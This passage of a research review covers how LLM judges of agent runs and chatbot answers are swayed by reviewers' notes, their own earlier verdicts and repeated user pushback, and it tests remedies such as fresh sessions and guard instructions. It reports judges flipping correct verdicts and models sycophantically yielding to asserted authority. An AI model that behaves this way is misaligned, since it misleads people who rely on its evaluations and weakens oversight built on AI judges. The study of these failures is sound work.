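Asserting a result influenced the judge much more than asking it to check. In one of the requests, the judge still read that an expert had flagged the errors, but also that someone should verify them. This request had only a third of the effect of the plain statement. A note that named a source without asserting anything had no more effect than filler text of the same length.

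Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in chat advice in *Ask Don't Tell*. They put the same debatable claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either as questions or as statements. Questions produced almost no sycophantic replies, while replies to statements and other assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' sycophancy scale. The scores rose further when the user expressed a firm conviction. These models were answering a user and had nothing to investigate, so the results show only that the contrast also occurs outside judging.

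Sonnet's task had no answer key for the errors. All the runs had failed, so some of the errors the judge added under the note's influence may have been real. The effects therefore measure how strongly a note influenced the judge, and only part of that influence may have been harmful.

In the ranking of sources, attributing a claim to a machine also gave it less weight than attributing it to nobody. Slightly different wording could explain part of the low figure for the earlier language-model judge. But Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found the same preference with matched wording. They told four models that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same yes-or-no answer. That answer was wrong about half the time. On a reading-comprehension test, the models followed wrong answers 36.5 percent of the time when they came from nine experts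 and 16.0 percent of the time when they came from nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so the models were responding to expertise and not simply to a human source.

Models may learn this ranking before any assistant training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. They measured how much a claim in the prompt raised the probability of the answer it named. Models that had only learned to continue ordinary text already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was almost always wrong. The researchers also compared ten pairs of claims across model families and test sets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same claim in the pair had the stronger effect before and after assistant training. A model could learn this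 ranking from text in which professors are usually right.

In the same experiment, mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Much of a named source's influence on these small models may therefore come from repeating the answer rather than from the source's authority. The multiple-choice format also gave the models no way to investigate.

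Brown and colleagues did not include the judge's own earlier verdict among the sources they ranked. In the moral dilemmas, the word "your" led some models to give their earlier verdict more weight, although the ranking might suggest that it would carry little, since it also comes from a language model.

### Notes of failure and notes of success

On the pass-or-fail question, notes of failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes of success did on four of the five datasets. The rates were 61 versus 34 percent for databases, 50 versus 18 percent for file tasks, 53 versus 14 percent for web research, and 28 versus 5 percent for command-line tasks. The pattern was reversed for software repairs, at 21 versus 36 percent.

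The pattern is less uniform across judges. With all the datasets pooled, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B were slightly more susceptible to notes of success than to notes of failure, because about half the runs were software repairs. Without those repairs, notes of failure harmed all four judges more.

The pass-or-fail question may make judges more likely to agree with notes of failure. One missed requirement fails a run, so a judge needs to doubt only one detail to agree with a note of failure, but must accept that every requirement was met to agree with a note of success. For the software repairs, Brown and colleagues point out that the agent's record often includes passing tests, which could make a false report of failure harder to believe. They also mention that the judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training. They tested none of these explanations.

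### Longer investigations

Judges did not consistently resist the note more often when they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues compared the number of turns a judge took with whether its verdict flipped. Longer investigations went with more harmful flips for the two Claude judges, Opus (correlation of 0.21) and Sonnet (0.23), but with fewer for GPT-OSS-120B (−0.27) and Qwen3-235B (−0.12).

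These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.23 means the number of turns accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in flips. They also don't show that investigating caused the flips, because the judges chose how long to continue. An ambiguous run takes longer to check and also makes the judge more likely to change its verdict. The datasets also differ in how long their runs take to check and how likely verdicts are to change, which could produce a correlation even if extra turns had no effect within any dataset.

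Causation could also run the other way, with the conflict prompting the longer investigation. In the database case, the judge already had clear evidence when it made three more checks to reconcile that evidence with the expert's claim. Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem, but establishing that would require randomly assigning longer and shorter investigations and comparing the flip rates.

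### When the note corrected a verdict

The note was right whenever the judge had been wrong, because it always contradicted the blind verdict. It led the four judges to correct 477 of their 1,041 wrong verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 corrected 81 verdicts and switched 78 from right to wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed, while Opus's accuracy fell by 14 points.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of models classify these helpful flips too. In 33 percent, the note led the judge to make a decisive check it had skipped before. In 38 percent, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29 percent it simply deferred and happened to be right.

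One of the better checks concerned lists of favourite films on the website of the Criterion Collection, a film distributor. An agent had claimed that the director Ari Aster's list included *Fanny and Alexander*, but the website blocked the page. Without a note, the judge found the claim plausible and passed the run in two of three attempts. With a note of failure that gave no hint of what was wrong, the judge looked up an archived copy, saw that the film was not on the list, and failed the run in all three.

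The note seems to lead to better investigation roughly as often as to worse, although the paper argues that better investigation is more common. The paper bases this on percentages of different totals, with better investigation accounting for 33 percent of helpful flips and under-investigation for 23 percent of harmful ones. The full experiment had 477 helpful flips and 730 harmful ones, so these percentages would give about 157 cases of better investigation and 168 of worse. This estimate is rough because the classified flips came from a smaller and more varied sample. The 157 cases would still be a benefit, and a guard instruction to disregard earlier verdicts might lose some of them.

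### Overruling listed evidence without an earlier verdict

Judges can rule against evidence they have found even when they have not been given an earlier verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence themselves and then ruled against part of it, although they could answer "conflicting" and the instructions told them not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted". The table covers four judges, tested on claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence.

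| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | Cases where its own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

In these cases, the judge had typically listed two pieces of evidence against its verdict, so it was overlooking more than one stray remark. In the other one-sided verdicts, the judge had listed no opposing evidence, so those look more like misreadings.

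In a separate test, the researcher asked the judges, in a new conversation that didn't mention a verdict, whether the evidence substantially supported the claim and whether it substantially contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported conflicting evidence in 29 of the 44 cases where it had originally taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 8 and 12 percent, respectively, of the one-sided cases they had judged correctly, so they weren't simply reporting conflict in every case. The other two judges failed the researcher's validity checks for this test.

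These verdicts may not all have been mistakes. A judge can list opposing evidence and still reasonably conclude that the other side outweighs it. For example, one claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", though many readers would accept "refuted". Two people independently reviewed 20 claims from the dataset, and there was no claim that both thought should keep the "conflicting" label.

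The evidence also differed between the two experiments. In *Cherry-pick Override*, there was evidence on both sides, and the judge had to decide how much the weaker side mattered. In the database case, every check supported a pass, and the judge gave a pass when it saw no note. A general tendency to disregard listed evidence would not explain why the judge disregarded it only after reading about the expert.

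## Judges that abandon a verdict when challenged

In several experiments, judges often reversed their verdicts when someone objected, even when the first verdict was right. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a judge that tends to defend its earlier verdicts. The objections came when the judge's own verdict was already in the conversation, unlike the expert's note in the work of Brown and colleagues, which came before the judge had decided anything.

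### Stable until someone objects

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each pick the better answer in 100 pairs of chatbot answers from two standard collections, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which gave 200 first verdicts. They then reran the original prompt, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the verdict. Some challenges cast doubt on it, some cited experts who disagreed, and some gave reasons. In the main test, every challenge favoured the answer that the judge had rejected.

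Two of the 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the prompt, and none changed after the neutral request. After a challenge, 49 percent reversed. Challenges that cited experts had the largest effect, reversing 74 percent.

The neutral result is weak evidence that a judge stands by its verdict. The researchers set the temperature to 0, and judges that started again from the same prompt also reached the same verdict 99 percent of the time. Seeing the first verdict could therefore do little to make them more consistent. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's hidden answers varied more between runs, so showing them could make a noticeable difference.

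Reversals were more common on close calls. When the two judges had initially agreed on a pair, 43 percent of challenged verdicts were reversed, compared with 75 percent when they had disagreed, although the second group had only 17 pairs.

### Choosing the favoured answer independently

The main test cannot distinguish a judge that adopts whichever answer the challenge favours from one that abandons any verdict when challenged. There are only two answers, and the challenge always favours the one the judge rejected, so both kinds of judge would switch to it. To separate them, Dutta and Moharir ran a second test in which they chose the favoured answer without regard to the first verdict, so about half the challenges favoured the answer the judge had already picked.

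In this counterbalanced test, judges reversed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. Their final verdicts favored the named answer 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent after a neutral request, so the challenges did not move judges toward that answer overall.

The 49 percent figure measures how often a judge reverses its verdict when the challenge opposes it. The 19.4 percent figure averages over challenges that oppose the verdict and challenges that favour it, and the comparison with the neutral request measures whether the judge can be steered. If the judges had reversed 49 percent of the time when the named answer opposed their verdict and never when it matched, about 24 percent of all verdicts would have reversed, all toward the named answer.

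The published averages show something else. Every reversal moves a verdict either toward the named answer or away from it, so, in percentages of all verdicts:

toward + away = 19.4

toward − away = −1.8

This gives 8.8 percent of verdicts changing toward the challenge's position and 10.6 percent changing away from it, assuming neutral requests changed no verdicts here either. Judges therefore abandoned about 18 percent of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and about 21 percent of those it supposedly favoured.

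One possible reason is that a challenge can sound like disagreement even when it names the judge's own answer. A judge told that some experts disagree may conclude that it was wrong and switch. The judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested also reversed most of their verdicts after a correction to the labels, even where the corrected labels supported those verdicts. But this explanation doesn't show why opposing challenges succeeded 49 percent of the time in one test and about 18 percent in the other. The tests must have differed in something besides which answer the challenge named, so the 49 percent is a poor guide to how often a judge would reverse in practice.

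### Harmful reversals and new reasons

Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs. Of the reversals in the main test that could be compared with them, 64 percent were harmful, meaning that the judge left the answer people preferred. That share depends heavily on how often the judges were right to begin with. They agreed with people on 68 percent of first verdicts, and they reversed 45 percent of those and 54 percent of the rest:

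(0.68 × 0.45) / (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54) ≈ 0.64

If these judges had reversed verdicts at random, 68 percent of their reversals would have been harmful. They were slightly better than random at choosing which verdicts to give up, but not by enough to make challenging them worthwhile. Agreement with people fell from 67 to 48 percent when the challenge cited experts. In the counterbalanced test, the same kind of challenge lowered agreement only from 63.7 to 60.5 percent, and the other two kinds didn't lower it.

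After a reversal, the judge's new rationale overlapped little with its old one, averaging 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir interpret this as rationalization after the fact. That may be right, but a rationale for answer B ought to differ from a rationale for answer A, even if the judge changed its mind for a good reason. The overlap between two rationales for the same verdict would be a useful baseline. A new rationale that never explains what was wrong with the old one would be a stronger sign of a problem, but an overlap score can't detect that.

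In a smaller run of 59 cases with successive challenges, many judges that reversed their verdict had returned to the original by the end. Verdicts differed from the original in 10 percent of cases after a message casting doubt, 39 percent after one citing experts, and 19 percent after one giving reasons. Judges that tended to stick to their latest verdict would have been harder to move back.

### Newer judges under repeated pressure

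GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. *Jagged Judges*, published by researchers at Meta in August 2026, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether a text came from an AI, and whether political answers hedged or refused. Each task had a two-option version and a version with a scale from 1 to 5. On the scale, a verdict generally counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

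The researchers challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. Most challenges followed a script, but in one version another language model wrote each new objection to fit the conversation. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the original after the first and tenth turns.

| Challenge | Two options | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% → 26.7% | 0.5% → 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% → 24.0% | 5.8% → 10.0% |
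| Expert with an argument | 21.5% → 26.0% | 6.2% → 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who agree | 32.3% → 43.5% | 22.0% → 39.6% |
| Scripted challenges in rotation | 21.7% → 37.1% | 8.5% → 23.7% |
| Objections written to fit | 30.5% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 44.5% |

Repetition and trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. As with the older models, stability under repetition was a poor predictor of how a judge would respond to an objection. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine judges under repetition, changing 2 percent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure.

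The paper's headline figures are higher than most of those in the table. It reports that judges reverse 25 to 71 percent of verdicts under scripted pushback and 62 to 91 percent when a model writes the objections. These figures match a range across tasks, averaged over all nine judges, although the wording suggests a range across judges. The lower range corresponds to the two-option tasks under the three-reviewer challenge, the strongest of the scripted ones. The higher range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, so it overstates how often a single conversation would change a verdict.

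Averaged over all tasks and kinds of pressure, GPT-5 changed 58 percent of its verdicts, while Grok-4.1 with reasoning turned on changed 19 percent. For most tasks, the researchers had picked borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety collection, scripted challenges changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the borderline items. Objections tailored to each case changed verdicts equally often on both.

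Where the right label was known, 56 to 63 percent of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70 percent under tailored objections. The paper concludes that pressure almost always makes judges less accurate. As with the 64 percent above, these shares need caution, because a two-option judge that is right 60 percent of the time would make 60 percent of its changes away from the right label if it reversed verdicts at random. The judges' accuracy still fell, but these shares alone don't show that the judges were worse at defending right verdicts than wrong ones.

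### Following the claim in view

One simple explanation may reconcile these results with the earlier ones. A judge may follow the most prominent claim in its prompt, which is its own verdict until someone objects and then the answer the objector supports. If so, an objection that names an answer should pull the judge toward it, and an objection that offers no alternative should have little effect.

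*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this on short factual questions with small open models, separating the effect of how a user responds, such as by objecting or agreeing, from the effect of any answer the user supplies. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Supplying a plausible wrong answer led models to abandon many correct answers. Objecting without supplying an answer made the models' answers less stable but didn't push them in any particular direction.

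When a judge choosing between two answers rejects one, the other is left, so it does not have to work out a new verdict. This may be why mild doubt in *Jagged Judges* changed 14 percent of two-option verdicts on the first turn but only 0.5 percent of those on the five-point scale. A score on that scale had to move at least two places to count as changed, which must also have contributed to the difference.

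Prominence alone can't explain the counterbalanced test, where the judges showed no net movement toward the named answer. It also doesn't easily explain the results of Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They gave eight models a rival answer with its reasoning, either as a user's reply to the model's own answer or side by side with that answer. The models saw both arguments either way. On average, they chose the rival answer 56 percent of the time when it came as a reply and 44 percent when the two were side by side. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, one of Dutta and Moharir's two judges, followed this pattern.

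This result is also hard to explain if models simply defend their earlier answers. The reply format puts the first answer in the model's own turn, and Khullar and colleagues found that this placement made models more lenient toward their own code. Here it was associated with more yielding, presumably because the conversation also contained an objection.

The manner of the objection had an even larger effect. When given a rival answer without reasons, models adopted it 24 percent of the time if formally asked to assess it, and 85 percent of the time if the user flatly asserted it in casual language. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar contrast between assertions and requests to check in the experiment on reviewers' notes. A claim's influence on a model therefore depends on how it is presented, as well as on whether the model sees it.

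### Holding on alone and overreacting to opposition

Kumaran and colleagues' findings suggest a different account, in which a model is too reluctant to change its visible answer when nothing opposes it but gives too much weight to opposition. The clearest case was GPT-4o, which almost never changed a visible answer unless an adviser disagreed. If this account is right, an earlier verdict should make an unchallenged judge less likely to change its mind but do little to prevent a reversal when the judge is challenged, and supportive messages should cause few reversals.

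Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide a good test of the first prediction. They gave recent models moral scenarios and planted an answer in the model's turn, either as a bare verdict or with a rationale the model had generated. They pooled results from the nine models that had completed every version of the test. Each conversation had a control that differed only in leaving out the user's objection.

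When the planted verdict was one the model rarely chose, a model that ignored its earlier answer would have switched back often. With no objection, the model switched at 53 percent of that expected rate when it saw only the verdict, and at 37 to 40 percent when it also saw a rationale. Written reasons therefore do make a model more likely to keep its verdict when nobody objects.

When the opposing opinion was mildly worded, a rationale supporting the model's usual verdict reduced the extra reversals by only about 3 percentage points compared with the verdict alone. The reduction was about 6 points in the five models with more room to improve. Filler that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the same effect, so a rationale's length and form seem to matter more here than its content.

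This pattern fits the account well, but other results don't. In the counterbalanced test, judges reversed about as often when the challenge named their own choice, which should have reinforced the verdict. Not every model overreacts to a challenge. In *Jagged Judges*, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7 percent of its verdicts after one scripted challenge, about as many as under trivial changes to the prompt. Many of the planted moral positions in Wang and Koch's experiment also survived a counterargument.

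A model can also repeat an answer without clinging to it. Tran followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Continuing to ask fixed two of them, and asking in a new conversation fixed none. The model had no earlier answer to defend in the new conversation, so it was making the same mistake again. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording.

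Huang and Zhang also compared messages that asserted the opposite verdict with messages that disputed the model's answer without asserting another. How far a model shifted after one kind of message barely predicted how far it shifted after the other. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 points after a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 5 after a mild dispute, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 13 and 22, respectively. Kumaran and colleagues tested only an adviser who gave an answer, so their measure of overreaction may not apply to a user who only expresses doubt.

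### Whether the model can work the answer out again

The studies also differ in how much reasoning lay behind the first verdict. Kumaran and colleagues asked about latitudes, which a model either recalls or doesn't. If that difference matters, we would expect a model to keep a verdict it worked out, and can work out again, when the objection is bad, but to abandon a guess. We would also expect more reasoning to reduce harmful reversals while still allowing corrections.

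The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), which varied how hard it was to refute a wrong answer that a user pushed for three turns. With reasoning turned off, eight models conceded 1.3 percent of the time on common facts and similar items. On logic puzzles, they conceded 6.4 percent of the time when a single clue ruled out the pushed answer and 29.7 percent when it took at least four. Both kinds of puzzle question used the same puzzles and clues, so the difference came from what the model had to check.

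Most of these concessions came when the model didn't know the answer. On the harder puzzle questions, models conceded in 35.5 percent of conversations when they couldn't reliably solve the problem and in 3.5 percent when they could. When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, the concession rates on these questions fell from 19.2 and 12.5 percent to zero.

In *Jagged Judges*, the three models run with reasoning turned on kept 79 to 81 percent of their verdicts when challenged, while the six run without it kept 42 to 70 percent. The two groups contain mostly different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But Grok-4.1 ran both ways, and it kept 81 percent with reasoning and 65 percent without.

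Written reasons alone offer much less protection. Dutta and Moharir's judges had explained their first verdicts and still reversed half of them in the main test. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that the answers models later abandoned were longer and more hedged than those they kept. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models usually yielded less when they reasoned before answering, but in some cases a model yielded only when it reasoned.

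A calculation can help a judge keep a correct verdict more than a general rationale does, because the model can work through it again. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with a planted answer. When a correct answer came with its full calculation, objections raised the reversal rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when only the result and verdict were visible. A faulty calculation could also make the model less likely to give up the wrong answer it led to. Still, across two kinds of objection, the model corrected the faulty calculation in 57 and 38 percent of replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6 and 4 percent. The benefit of a correct calculation was uncertain on a fresh set of problems, so the result needs to be replicated.

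### Stubbornness and yielding together

A low reversal rate can mean that a judge weighs objections well or that it ignores them. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) therefore measures two failures on the same questions. One is adopting a user's unsupported answer, and the other is keeping the original answer when the prompt contains evidence for a different one.

Comparisons between models suggest that models less prone to abandoning correct answers can be more prone to keeping wrong ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models claims that contradicted their answers, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. It adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy,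 the figures were 27 and 98 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This is evidence that models don't yield mainly to please the reader. They seem to treat the claim as information and often give it too much weight.

Gemma sometimes held to an earlier answer too firmly and sometimes gave one up too easily, which can't be explained by a single fixed weight for all new claims. Both errors can occur if a model treats its own earlier answer as extra evidence and also gives objections too much weight. This account best fits Gemma and GPT-4o, but it must also include how easily the model can check its answer to explain why the same objection fails on an easy fact and succeeds on a hard puzzle.

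A reversal is also more likely to be a correction when the judge checks its work. On the arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15 percent of replies when there was no objection and in 70 to 91 percent under most of the civil objections. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually reversed without showing any work, and when given an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge comparing two chatbot answers has no calculation to redo, which may partly explain why a message claiming expert disagreement could overturn three quarters of the verdicts in Dutta and Moharir's main test.

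## What reduces the bias and what it costs

The surest way to stop an earlier verdict from influencing a judge is to leave it out of the prompt. Most of the experiments described so far do this in one condition, but only as a control. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant history the direct safeguard, though they didn't test it as a remedy. Results from their blind condition suggest that the benefit would vary widely between judges. Leaving out the prior scores in that experiment would lose no useful information, because the scores were random.

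A real earlier verdict usually carries some information, so removing it can lower accuracy. The judges that Preiss and Yang tested became more accurate when they saw specialists' scores, and would lose that gain if the scores were removed. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, by contrast, removing the expert's note would restore the 14 points of accuracy that Claude Opus 4.7 lost but would not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing only part of the history can also do harm. Gemma overreacted more strongly to an adviser's objection when its own first answer was hidden.

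### Moving the work to a fresh conversation

A judge reviewing its own work may have no explicit verdict to delete, but a developer can copy the work into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used this setup as their baseline, and GPT-5 separated its good patches from its bad ones best in that setup. They consider the bias relatively easy to avoid this way. The drawback is that a new conversation has to process the work again, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation.

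*Cross-Context Review* tests the remedy directly. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 texts (code, technical documentation and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The table gives averages over three runs, or two for the single review. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | F1 |
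|---|---|---|---|
| Single review, same session | The work and the conversation that produced it | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same session | The same, plus the first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The work and the request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The review in a fresh session beat the second review in the original session by 6.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). This comparison is the closest to a test of hiding an earlier verdict, because the second reviewer could see the first review. But the gap shrank from 18.5 points in the first run to nothing by the third. The fresh review was not reliably better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26).

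The second review may also have scored badly for a reason other than bias. A model that can see its first list of errors might leave them out of the second, and the paper did not track individual errors from one review to the next. The fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, which could have favoured either side. The author also discarded one run of the single review because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. With that run included, the fresh session would have scored higher than the single review too. The evidence therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't establish that the first review should be done in one.

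### Telling the judge to ignore the history

If the earlier verdict has to stay in the prompt, a developer can tell the judge to disregard it. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes were only for tracking and should be disregarded. In another version of the prompt, they asked for a step-by-step analysis of each criterion before the score. They tested both versions on the summary about relativity, with 100 calls for each of the four prior scores and 100 without history.

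| Prompt | Mean score, no history | Mean score, prior score shown | Shift | Rise per extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |

With the warning, the size of the prior score stopped mattering, but the average shift stayed about the same. The prior-score prompt contains both a number and a statement that an earlier version failed. GPT-4.1 may have ignored the number but still been influenced by the statement, although the warning covered both.

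In straight-line fits to each prompt's scores without the warning, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.82 points, and a prior score of 3.9 lowered it by about 0.05. With the warning, each lowered it by about 0.46. The warning nearly halved the shift after a very low score but increased it after a near pass, and drafts in a revision loop may often be near passes.

The result also depends on which blind score is the baseline, because the warning itself raised the blind score (the one given without history) by about a quarter of a point. The warned judge's score with history, 4.043, is 0.20 below the plain judge's blind score of 4.245. That is about half the original gap, and 4.043 is above the acceptance threshold of 4.0. Nobody knows what score the summary deserved, so we can't tell from this experiment which comparison is fairer.

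Step-by-step reasoning raised the blind score but left the score with history almost unchanged, so the gap between them grew. It also nearly doubled the influence of the prior score's value. It used 18 percent more tokens per call than the plain prompt, while the warning used 6 percent more.

The compliance messages are more informative because people had supplied the correct labels. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly, first without an earlier label and then with a wrong one.

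| Prompt | 222 messages the classifier got wrong | 219 messages the classifier got right | All 441 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 → 25 | 167 → 150 | 215 → 175 |
| Warning | 66 → 50 | 163 → 163 | 229 → 213 |
| Step by step | 82 → 50 | 149 → 137 | 231 → 187 |

The warning brought the net loss to zero on the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. Seven of the 163 correct verdicts still changed to the wrong label, but improvements on other messages offset them. On the mislabelled messages, the warned judge still made 16 fewer corrections when it saw the wrong label. Overall, the warned judge did about as well when it saw wrong labels (213) as the plain judge did with none (215).

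Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct the classifier's errors but made it worse on the other messages. It also did not reduce the harm from wrong labels. The judge lost 44 correct verdicts to them when it reasoned step by step, compared with 40 under the plain prompt. Every label in the test was wrong, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make the judge disregard correct labels.

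### Four remedies for judges with tools

Brown and colleagues measured both effects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the expert's note that always contradicted its blind verdict. Their simplest remedy was a one-line guard instruction saying that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. They also tried an evidence checklist, which required the judge to work out the task's requirements, cite an observation supporting each one, and pass the run only if every requirement had support.

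The other two remedies came from observing the judge's runs. The learned skill was a short set of instructions drawn from past runs, such as to verify claims and keep to the literal requirements. The sufficiency gate was a second pass, without tools, that overturned a failing verdict unless the judge had cited a specific failure it had observed.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
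|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Learned skill | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Sufficiency gate | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The checklist did little to prevent harmful flips, perhaps because a judge that sides with the note can usually find something to cite, such as the real difference between "huqin" and "erhu" in the museum case. The gate preserved nearly all the helpful flips, but it acts only on failing verdicts and can't protect a judge from a note that falsely claims success. The researchers wrote the guard and the skill knowing the judge would face an authority's note, so they expect remedies written without that knowledge to do worse.

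### When the guard gains correct verdicts

Brown and colleagues conclude that remedies that suppress harmful flips often reduce helpful ones even more. The guard cut helpful flips by 18 percentage points and harmful flips by 13. But helpful flips are measured as a share of wrong verdicts and harmful flips as a share of correct ones, so the guard's overall effect depends on how many verdicts of each kind there are.

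Take 100 agent runs, of which the judge gets 75 right in the blind condition. A note then contradicts all 100 verdicts. Without the guard, the judge gives up 13.5 correct verdicts and corrects 7.5 wrong ones, which leaves 69 correct. With the guard, it gives up 3.75 and corrects 3, which leaves 74.25. If p is the judge's blind accuracy as a fraction, the guard's gain per 100 runs is:

13p − 18(1 − p) = 31p − 18

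The guard increases the number of correct verdicts if the judge's blind accuracy, p, is above about 58 percent and reduces it if p is lower.

| Correct in the blind condition | Correct with the note | Correct with the note and guard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| 65 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| 75 | 69.0 | 74.3 |
| 90 | 76.8 | 86.7 |

The first column also shows the result of deleting the note. Deleting it works better than guarding against it when blind accuracy is above about 71 percent, so the guard is the best of the three choices only between 58 and 71 percent.

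Real notes often agree with the judge, and those that do should cause few flips. If so, the 58 percent applies only to the disagreements. Suppose the judge is right 75 percent of the time and an independent reviewer is right 90 percent of the time. They disagree on 30 runs in 100, and the judge is right on 7.5 of those. The guard would then result in about three fewer correct verdicts per 100 runs. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the guard would result in between two and three more. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the notes are before deciding whether to guard against them.

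The break-even point also depends on the starting rates. In the main experiment, notes overturned 11 percent of Sonnet's correct verdicts and corrected 33 percent of its wrong ones, rather than 18 and 30 percent, so the researchers must have used different runs or counted flips differently. If the guard lowered these rates to the same 5 and 12 percent, the break-even point would be about 78 percent. Sonnet's blind accuracy was 75 percent, so the guard would make it slightly less accurate.

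Rewording the note as a request to check might be better than guarding against the note, since such requests swayed Sonnet much less than assertions did. A request might reduce deference while keeping the extra investigation that produced some of the helpful flips, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy would improve.

### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues try to make the judge commit to its evidence before it can state a preference. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three turns. In the first, the judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support them, but gives no scores or verdict. In the second, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only these notes, which it can no longer change. In the third, it combines the scores into a ranking and uses the notes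 to justify it.

They compared this with the plain prompt and with a structured prompt that named the same four criteria but didn't lock any evidence. The table gives the range across the five judges, and its last column shows how often a judge changed its verdict after seeing that the labels had been swapped.

| Prompt | Ties without labels | Ties with swapped labels | Verdicts changed after the correction |
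|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Four criteria, no lock | 71–84% | 7–21% | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 82–92% | 5–22% |

Most of these ties were probably right, since the people who checked a sample of the pairs also called nearly all of them ties. The structured prompt also produced many ties, but most disappeared when labels were present.

The locked notes may not explain this stability. If a judge scores in whole points, two nearly identical summaries will often get the same total, even when a label has influenced a note or two. A judge that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly stable. Because the tests with labels used almost equal pairs, they don't show whether Proof-Before-Preference still identifies the better summary when there is one.

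The ties are also a problem for a developer who needs preferences, for example to rank models. Without labels, only 6 to 18 percent of the comparisons produced a winner. The method also takes several turns, and the researchers did not measure the added time or expense.

In another test, they padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. Verdicts moved toward the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 with the structured prompt, and no more than 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. Asking for more structured reasoning therefore increased the influence of an irrelevant cue, as it did in GPT-4.1's scores on the relativity summary.

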